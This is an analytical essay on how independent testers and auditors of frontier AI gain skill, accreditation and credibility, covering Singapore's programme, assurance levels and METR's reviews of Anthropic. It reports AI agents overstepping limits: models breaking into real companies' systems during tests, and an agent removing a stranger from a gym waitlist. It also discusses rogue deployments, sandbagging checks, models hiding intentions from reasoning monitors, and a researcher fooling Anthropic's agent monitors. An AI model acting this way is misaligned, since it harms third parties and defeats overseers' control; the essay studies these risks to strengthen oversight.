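The network could measure whether teams are learning with little extra work. In November 2024, the highest and lowest first scores on GSM8K were 6.5 points apart. Organisers could begin every exercise by having each team separately run a benchmark with a well-established correct score, then track whether that gap shrinks over time. They could also plant faults in the testing software, such as a missing file or a broken parser, and count how many teams notice before reporting their results. This would measure whether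 people can recognise a broken test, which the easy stages are supposed to teach.

Such a measurement would have to cover each institute separately, because they did not all practise the same work. Singapore ran most of the tests in the language exercise and the main fraud and leakage tests in the agent exercise, while many of the others mainly translated prompts and reviewed replies. Reviewing is useful practice, but it doesn't teach anyone to set up a test. Some institutes took on more in the agent exercise, where Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, and France tried a different set of instructions for the judges.

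People outside government also gained experience. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), Australia's contribution to the language exercise drew on a university institute, the national science agency and organisations such as Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence.

### Guidance for new testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, by then under its present name, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026 as guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who are independent of the developer. The guidance covers only automated evaluations, in which software or a judge model does the grading. The network chose these because they will probably be among the first tests that new evaluators run.

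Much of the advice would have prevented problems that the joint exercises ran into. Evaluators should start with small runs to check that the test works, keep complete logs, read transcripts of failures and compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones. They should also check their first results against published scores and investigate any large difference. A lone tester could catch a parsing error like Singapore's this way, if the benchmark has published scores.

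The network also recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts. Testers use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, and 70% to 80% of the questions to improve their prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the score they report. If they tune and score on the same questions, the prompts may suit those questions in particular, and the score will overstate what the model can do on new ones. The network calls mixing these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. The percentages are only a starting point, and they work badly for small benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the final score would depend on eight to 12 of them.

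The guidance leaves out most of what a frontier audit needs. It doesn't cover red teaming, tests of agents, or propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes the design of new evaluations, the interpretation of results, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. The network says many of the practices also apply to agents, which is plausible for habits such as reading transcripts and checking judges. But it presents no evidence that people who begin with automated evaluations do better at the excluded work later. Its members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

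UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice published by France's institute, INESIA, for evaluators who are short of time, money or access. INESIA advises them to establish first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They can then begin with lightweight tests for any sign of a problem that deserves a closer look.

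Like the UK institute's three tiers of tests, this approach stages a single investigation, not a tester's training. Suppose the light test flags 70% of flawed models and the full investigation then finds the flaw in 80% of those. The whole process would detect 56% of flawed models, and the 30% that the light test missed would never be fully investigated. INESIA's opening question helps evaluators decide whether that loss is acceptable. If a regulator would insist on a full investigation regardless of the light test's result, evaluators could still use the light test to debug their setup, but they shouldn't use it to decide which models to skip.

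### Singapore's route from pilot to accreditation

Singapore has built its testing programme around finished applications, the form in which users encounter AI. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and did the testing between March and May 2025.

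Testing an application is different from testing the model inside it. The application also includes data sources and other software, which can fail in their own ways, and the acceptable error rate depends on the use. A mistake that hardly matters in a customer service chatbot may be dangerous in a clinic. A benchmark score for the model doesn't measure failures in the other components or establish an acceptable error rate, so the tester and the deployer have to work out together what to test.

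The main lesson IMDA and the foundation drew was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. The joint exercises support this, since human reviewers repeatedly caught errors that judge models had missed. The organisers also used the pilot to write a starter kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing generative AI applications.

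In July 2025 they turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which introduces companies that build or use such applications to specialist testers. The AI Verify Foundation expected the sandbox to give deployers evidence that their products were reliable and testers a chance to refine their methods. By May 2026, the sandbox had tested 30 applications, The Edge Singapore reported.

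Testing 30 applications offers more varied experience than running one benchmark 30 times. But there is no complete list of a real product's flaws to check results against, so the firms may have learned a good deal about customers' needs without learning how often they miss problems. The sandbox's organisers could partly address this by planting a few faults in a copy of each application and checking which ones the testers find.

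On 14 October 2026 the foundation launched an accreditation programme that builds on the sandbox, and accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were among the seven that had expressed early interest in May. The accreditation covers only specific kinds of testing, and IMDA's chief executive stressed in AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) that it doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system.

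The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, lists criteria that include technical competence, track record, financial health and capacity to do the work. Assessors check a firm's testing services against guidelines such as the starter kit, which should keep out firms without a sound method. However, the criteria don't mention a scored test on applications with known flaws, so a customer can't tell from the accreditation how many problems a firm is likely to miss. They also don't mention taking part in the pilot or the sandbox, so although the standards were developed in stages, a firm can meet them without having gone through those stages itself. The process also differs greatly from a frontier audit, because the pilot and sandbox tested applications rather than the underlying models or their developers.

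On the day of the first accreditations, IMDA announced another starter kit, this one for testing agents. It draws on the sandbox and on the work of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which led the fraud and leakage tests. The kit's guidance, like that in the report on those tests, is to examine an agent's steps as well as the final result. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only the booking could have missed both actions.

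Each accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must reapply. The foundation could use these renewals to collect the evidence that the joint exercises did not. It could give every firm a set of applications at the start, some with planted faults and some without, and a new set of similar difficulty a year later. With five firms and ten applications each, only a large change would be distinguishable from chance, but the foundation could combine the results as more firms joined.

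## Third-party assessments of frontier developers so far

Singapore's accredited firms test finished applications. A few other groups have assessed the companies that build the underlying models, using information those companies don't publish. One of them, the nonprofit METR, has done this often enough to show how an assessor's work changes over time and how much of that change depends on what companies let it see.

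### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
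| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least; grey-box access, computing records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
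| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, do limited red teaming, read what the company gives them and interview key staff. At AAL-2, they also repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, check whether the model is deliberately underperforming, and use a statistical signature to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. At AAL-3, auditors monitor models and computing continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 uses methods from arms control. Several separately chosen teams check the same company, employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden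 computing, and engineers destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering.

An AAL-1 auditor of Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers could do little more than attack them and read Anthropic's account of how they work. The auditor would need AAL-2 to check that the tested version is the one in production, and AAL-3 to find out who inside the company uses the model without the classifiers. At AAL-4, the auditor could also look for a hidden copy of the model.

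### Why the levels are not stages of learning

An assurance level grades an audit's conclusion and reflects little of the auditor's experience. Even a veteran team can reach only AAL-1 if it has three weeks and no internal records, because skill doesn't make up for missing access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes called their work for METR "relatively lightweight" because they had relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. At the time, other METR staff were working inside Anthropic with far more access.

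The levels would form a training sequence only if work at one level prepared auditors for the next. Some skills probably carry over, such as designing tests and reading a company's documents sceptically, but the auditors' assumptions about the company change. At AAL-1 they largely accept what the company tells them, and at AAL-2 they still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-4 they have to assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. A team could complete ten AAL-1 audits without learning whether the companies' statements were true, so it would get almost no feedback on its ability to detect deception. The highest level also needs specialists in cryptography and hardware, and auditors don't acquire those skills by testing chatbots.

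Brundage and colleagues favour learning on the job. They propose a foundational credential with specialist endorsements, and would let people without credentials do limited parts of real audits. They also want companies to urgently start piloting AAL-3. These proposals are reasonable, but the paper doesn't test whether auditors who have worked at one level do better at the next.

### METR's first review of a risk report

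Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In August 2025 it gave METR a draft of the first one, on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company or its customers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published ten weeks later, agreed that the risk was low. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits.

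METR's most productive method was a questionnaire in which it listed the assumptions behind its assessment and asked Anthropic to confirm or correct each one. One assumption concerned whether training had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. Such a penalty may teach a model to leave those intentions out and still act on them, which would make its reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Finding this error required someone who understood why the answer mattered, but no special tools.

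METR had more trouble checking the other answers. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used in training had increased from earlier models to Opus 4. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but by publication it had completed only one such interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

One interview is weak evidence that the company's answers are accurate. Suppose one in five of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted those answers and would say so. Interviewing one relevant employee at random would reveal the contradiction 20% of the time. Fifteen such interviews would reveal it about 96% of the time, since 1 − 0.8^15 is about 0.96. Some of the employees interviewed in this case had volunteered after a call on the company's messaging system, so their fifteen interviews might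 have been less informative than that.

Anthropic had argued that its own audits would catch misalignment, citing exercises in which human and AI auditors found planted behaviours. In its review, METR replied that these behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the exercises provided little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated ones.

### A survey with a missing answer

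The next spring, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

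METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several flaws in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees had at first given higher answers, and Anthropic followed up only with those five, which could bias the results. The risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, as METR (2026) noted in the original version of its review, one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

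METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research.

This is the clearest case in METR's published work of earlier experience helping with a later audit. METR had run randomised trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity, and cited them as a reason to doubt that employees could judge such effects accurately in a survey. It could also draw on its earlier measurements of how several Claude models handled software tasks. However, the trials were themselves demanding experiments, so the case is better evidence for the value of broad research experience than for starting with easy tools.

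### Inside four companies

Building an independent argument is harder than reviewing a company's. METR tried to build one in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

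Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning. An external scan of the finished model could not have produced either finding.

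The companies could not veto the public report, but they could withhold their own non-public information. Any of them could also have left the pilot silently before approving the use of that information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

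### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its deepest assessment so far, METR estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

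METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

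METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but it also says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they did in 2025, when the redactions were small. Deeper access probably made METR's conclusions more accurate, but it also made them harder for others to verify.

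### An incident that nobody had noticed

Assessors rarely know in advance which problems a real assessment should find, but an incident can reveal some of them. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate, its staff found a set that the first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

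In March, METR (2026) published its assessment of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. The report could not have mentioned the January incident, because Anthropic didn't yet know about it. In that incident the model was recklessly pursuing its assigned task and was not trying to sabotage anyone, so the omission doesn't show that METR's assessment was wrong. But a reviewer who relies on a company's own records can't find what the company has overlooked in them. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and expect auditors to overcome it only at AAL-3 and above, with methods such as a full accounting of the company's computing.

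Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents for at least eight weeks. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

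Investigations like this could also help train auditors. When an incident comes to light, assessors could go back to earlier reviews of the same company and ask what a reviewer would have needed in order to find it. In this case, a reviewer would have needed the test transcripts, a complete list of where the company stored them, and some reason to look for signs of a real internet connection. More skill at questioning the model would probably not have helped.

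### Whether METR got better with practice

METR's assessments grew more ambitious over 15 months, but not in a steady progression.

| Subject | When METR did the work | Main access | What the companies could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | August to October 2025 | Unredacted risk report, written answers, calls with staff | Review it for confidential information |
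| Rogue deployments at four companies | February to March 2026 (assessment window) | Best internal models and non-public information | Withhold their own information, but not block the report |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | March to April 2026 | Private supplement and written answers | Veto it |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Published October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto it |
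| Speed of research at Anthropic | August to October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information |

METR reused what it had learned. The questionnaire it gave Anthropic in 2025 resembled one from an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, and the spring review drew on private material from the previous review. The companies also learned what assessors ask for and how to share it, which probably made the later projects quicker to arrange.

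It is harder to say whether METR became better at finding problems. Its first review initially listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of them in the meantime. The review therefore improved the risk report, but nobody knows how many issues METR missed. METR also had more access and more staff for its later assessments, which addressed different questions. METR says its conclusions about the four companies needed fewer caveats than its earlier work because of the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access. An equally skilled newcomer with the same access might have done as well, although companies may have been willing to grant that access only because METR had a record of handling secrets responsibly.

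That possibility is a reason to start with modest assessments. Even if early work taught an assessor nothing, it could show a company that the assessor won't leak its secrets. But an assessor can earn the company's trust partly by being easy to work with, which doesn't help the public.

### Other pilots

Brundage and colleagues also point to the safety assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic carried out on each other's models. Staff at a rival laboratory have about as much relevant skill as anyone, so these exchanges may be good practice. But each company is assessing a competitor that it knows will assess it in return, so outsiders have reason to discount both harsh and lenient findings.

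Miles Brundage, who led the writing of the assurance levels, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits, as Fortune (2026) reported. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described plans for some pilot audits but said that AVERI was "not trying to be the auditors exactly". It aims to show that such audits can be done and leave others to do them at scale. No completed AVERI pilot appears to be public yet.

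### The forecasts and the December deadline

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The AAL-2 forecast looks partly right. METR's autumn assessment had the duration, internal records and staff interviews that AAL-2 requires, but it covered only one question about one company, whereas an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's broader safety practices. AAL-3 is further away because it requires an engagement lasting several years, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic fell far short of that. An AAL-3 audit could perhaps begin in early 2027, but it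 could not give several years of assurance until 2029 or so.

Political events have moved faster than assessment methods. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. On 3 December the White House published dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

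The commitments, as Stan lists them, do not specify a deadline, scope or level of assurance for the audits. None of the six companies appears to have announced which auditor it will hire under the accord. The commitments also do not specify who will check the auditors' work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

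Four weeks is enough to sign a contract but hardly enough for even the shortest AAL-1 audit. The timing is also awkward because the auditors will arrive a month before the companies must have minimum standards for them to check. The auditors and companies could use January to agree on access and test whether the proposed standards are specific enough to audit.

There may be too few experienced people to do much more than that. Running a project the size of METR's autumn assessment at each of the six companies would take about 15 people working full-time for eleven weeks, and would answer only one question about each company. Money is less of an obstacle. At the estimated prices, AAL-1 audits of all six would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million, and AAL-2 audits about $6 million or more.

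### Is a gradual build-up too slow?

The obvious objection to training auditors in stages is that AI will keep advancing while they train. If METR's central estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic will make as much progress in the 18 months a team spends working through the tools as it used to make in three years. The models the team practised on would be long out of date, and some of its methods might be too.

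Even experienced assessors struggle to keep up with new models. METR stated that its spring review, which covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model Anthropic already had. METR's review of the July models came out in November, 16 weeks later. At twice the old pace of AI progress, models advance as much in 16 weeks as they previously did in more than seven months. In the spring, METR had expected that within months AI agents would become substantially more able to sustain a rogue deployment.

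The estimate of a doubled pace is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR got 1.4 times the earlier rate when it included models from all developers. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. A strict sequence would be slow even at the old pace, because an AAL-3 engagement takes several years. If auditors started one in early 2027 and had to complete it before attempting AAL-4, they could not begin AAL-4 until about 2029, well after late 2027, the date Brundage and colleagues consider possible. Their forecast therefore assumes that work on the levels overlaps.

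That is also their answer to the objection. They want AAL-1 audits of all frontier AI now and AAL-2 audits of the leading companies soon. Meanwhile, other teams would pilot the deeper methods, starting with existing procedures, such as intensive vetting of the people who see the most sensitive material, and adding newer technology as it matured. As of January 2026, for example, the tools for testing a model without revealing its secrets or the auditor's had worked only on small models not in commercial use.

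Working in parallel saves time but requires more skilled people at once, and they are already scarce. If the best auditors are all busy with AAL-3 pilots, beginners will carry out the AAL-1 audits without much help, but the pilots will be worse if those auditors stay with the AAL-1 audits. Mixed teams are a plausible compromise, with newcomers doing defined parts of a real audit under an experienced lead. Newcomers would then practise on complete investigations from the start, which the training research supports over long practice on separate parts. The lead could also correct their mistakes before anyone relies on the result.

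The speed of AI development also makes some skills go out of date sooner than others. Knowledge of a particular jailbreak or scanner may be useless within a year. But the habit of comparing a company's accounts will still be useful when the models have changed. METR, for example, noticed that Anthropic's published summary of its survey did not match what the company had said in correspondence. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture only once or twice a year, and leave the fastest-changing ones to automated monitoring. A short training programme could therefore spend less time mastering each tool and more time judging evidence.

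People may read too much into early, shallow audits. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion, auditors found no evidence during a three-week evaluation that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A company could easily shorten this to say that independent auditors had found its model safe. With almost no effort, the six companies could make that harder by publishing each audit's result alongside its assurance level, its length and the access auditors had.

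## What lets outsiders rely on an auditor's results

An insurer deciding whether to cover a product built on a frontier model may have only a few public pages from an auditor. It lacks the access and staff to repeat the auditor's work, and the model's developer may have redacted the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's autumn assessment. A regulator may be able to read the full report but still can't tell from it what the auditor missed.

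Before relying on a clean report, an insurer needs reason to believe that the auditor would have found and reported a serious problem. Staged practice can help auditors find problems, but it doesn't change the money, contracts and personal ties that mostly determine whether they report what they find.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most organisations that assess frontier AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR relies on donations, including some from the UK's AI Security Institute, but AI companies also give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An assessor that takes no fee still needs a company's cooperation to see its next model, so it may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead the company to withdraw access.

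As a basic safeguard, an auditor's payment must not depend on the result. An auditor may still soften a finding to win next year's contract, so some professions limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers would struggle to meet either limit. With six clients paying equal fees, each would provide about 17% of its income. To bring each down to 10%, the firm would have to earn 40% of its income elsewhere. It could earn that by testing ordinary companies' chatbots, which is where a staged path usually begins. Keeping those easier clients would therefore make a firm somewhat more independent.

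Someone other than the developer could also pay. Insurers have a financial incentive to measure risk accurately, but an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million has little reason to fund a search for problems that could cost society far more. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund that developers would pay into, initially through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This would weaken the financial tie between a company and its auditor. But if the industry body also decided which auditors to fund, developers could still influence auditors as a group. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model, because little evidence shows which works best.

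Even an honest auditor can't protect readers if the company chooses which reports to publish. Suppose a company privately hires three auditors and publishes a clean report if any of them writes one. The table uses the earlier assumptions of a 20% chance of a hidden problem and a 5% false alarm rate, and assumes the auditors' mistakes are unrelated.

| Each auditor's detection rate | Chance of a problem after a clean report, if the company hires one auditor and must publish | Chance of a problem after a clean report, if the company can pick from three |
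|---|---|---|
| 51% | 11% | 18% |
| 77% | 6% | 12% |
| 90% | 3% | 6% |

If the company can pick from three reports, training that raises the detection rate from 77% to 90% halves the remaining risk, from 12% to 6%. Requiring publication would also halve the 12% risk, without any training. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to pick among reports. A public register in which auditors entered every engagement on the day they signed the contract would also help, because readers could notice a missing report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

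Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the developers and own shares in them, which can make it harder for them to audit independently. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. If a long waiting period for former employees would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task.

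Companies could also set up internal audit departments, which report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that in-house auditors can see sensitive information with less risk of leaks, but raise more doubts about independence than an outside firm would. Such a department could find problems that outsiders can't, but an insurer would still want an outside opinion.

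### Who owns the tools

Two well-known testing tools changed hands in the first half of 2026, in opposite directions. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating and running AI agents at work. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the tool open source and keep supporting other companies' models. They reported that more than 350,000 developers had used it.

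*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the development of Petri, its auditing agent, to a nonprofit in May. Anthropic said it wanted Petri to stay independent of any AI lab so that people would see its results as neutral and credible.

Open code limits how far an owner can quietly favour its own models. Anyone can read Promptfoo's attacks, keep using an older version or maintain a separate copy. The owner still decides which new attacks to develop and sets the defaults, which most users accept. Nothing in the announcements suggests that OpenAI will abuse this position, but an insurer reading a Promptfoo-based audit of an OpenAI model would still have to consider the possibility.

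Petri's move removes that worry about Anthropic but leaves others. Anthropic still uses Petri to assess its own models, which is self-assessment no matter who maintains the software. Users also choose the auditor and judge models, which may come from the company under test. Readers would need to know which models were chosen and who funds Meridian Labs.

A team that follows the usual order of tools will probably start with software from a company it may later audit. Nvidia makes Garak and OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, and both companies have promised under the White House accord to hire outside auditors. The team can still use these tools, and it can disclose who owns them, record the version it used, and repeat the most important tests with a tool from someone else.

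### Tests of skill and tests of procedure

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme in which the basic credential for individuals would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Organisations would earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and quality management systems. Governments could require accreditation in public procurement, and an overseer could revoke it, which would give auditors something to lose. These requirements are reasonable, but they test knowledge and procedure, and the proposal does not include a scored search for hidden flaws.

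Existing standards for certifiers also focus on procedure. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, objectives and processes for AI. The certificate covers how a company organises its work, so a company could earn it and still release a model with a hidden flaw.

ISO/IEC's final draft barred certifiers from advising the companies they certify on managing AI and from doing those companies' internal audits. It required audit teams to know about AI and the relevant law but let each certifier decide how much the teams had to know. The published edition has a clause on demonstrating knowledge and experience, but a team can have years of experience without knowing its detection rate.

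ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, comes closer to measuring skill. It requires laboratories to validate their methods and, where suitable comparisons exist, to check their results against those of other laboratories. Frontier AI auditors don't appear to have a regular programme for comparing results in this way.

Staged practice could fill this gap if someone other than the team chose the targets and scored the results. A team that reports its own practice results can leave out poor ones or choose easy models. If an outside body supplied both flawed and sound models and published every team's results, the last stage of training could also serve as an exam. The exam would be expensive, because showing both a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate can take 88 targets or more. The body would also have to keep replacing the models as the answers leaked.

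Accreditation bodies may also require things that small, skilled teams can't provide. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 required certifiers to have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. A similar rule for frontier audits could prevent a twenty-person team from auditing a company with billions in revenue. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of lawsuits may already lead auditors to refuse the riskiest systems. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as it doesn't free both the auditor and the developer from liability.

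### Work that somebody else can check

Readers don't have to trust an auditor as much if another expert could check the work. Pre-registration is one way to allow this. The auditor writes down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. In the institutes' first joint exercise, one model's reading scores ranged from 73 to 83 depending on the prompt. An auditor who chose the prompt after seeing the scores could report whichever one the client preferred.

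A developer could also use a published plan to prepare for the tests. The auditor can avoid this by leaving a sealed copy with an oversight body or by publishing a hash, a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the plan's contents but would no longer match if somebody edited the plan. Auditors also need freedom to follow unexpected leads, so the report should separate the tests they planned from those they added later.

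In re-performance, a second auditor gets the same access and repeats the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest this as a way to inspect audits, and propose measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That rate can make auditors look more consistent than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. If two auditors each flagged 20% of models at random, they would agree 68% of the time, mostly because they would both pass the same models. Agreement of 84% would therefore be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the auditors were right, because both might miss the same flaws.

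Disagreement between auditors is also hard to interpret because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes, a model's outputs vary with its version, its settings and chance. If a second auditor gets a different result, the first did not necessarily make a mistake, and the second has to repeat the test many times to find out. Because a moderate-assurance audit costs about $1 million or more, an overseer would probably repeat only the most important steps of a random sample of audits.

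Canada's AI safety institute says evaluators should disclose as much as possible by default. Its post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends publishing at least the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. A model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better.

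The institute makes exceptions for dangerous material, jailbreak methods and test questions that developers could train on. For example, an evaluator who withholds questions about biological weapons can still describe how experts wrote and checked them, and perhaps include invented examples. The public would get that description, trusted government bodies might see more under suitable controls, and the developer might need the details to fix the problem.

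Staged practice does more to make a team's work checkable than to make the team independent. A team that has learned to keep Garak's full reports, PyRIT's conversations and Petri's settings will find it much easier to give a second auditor a complete record, though its contract must also allow this.

### Public methods and private tests

Open-source tools let a second auditor run the same attacks with the same settings. They also let a developer run those attacks first and train the model until it passes. Even if the developer does not deliberately train for known tests, the selection effect Apollo Research describes can favour models that are good at passing them.

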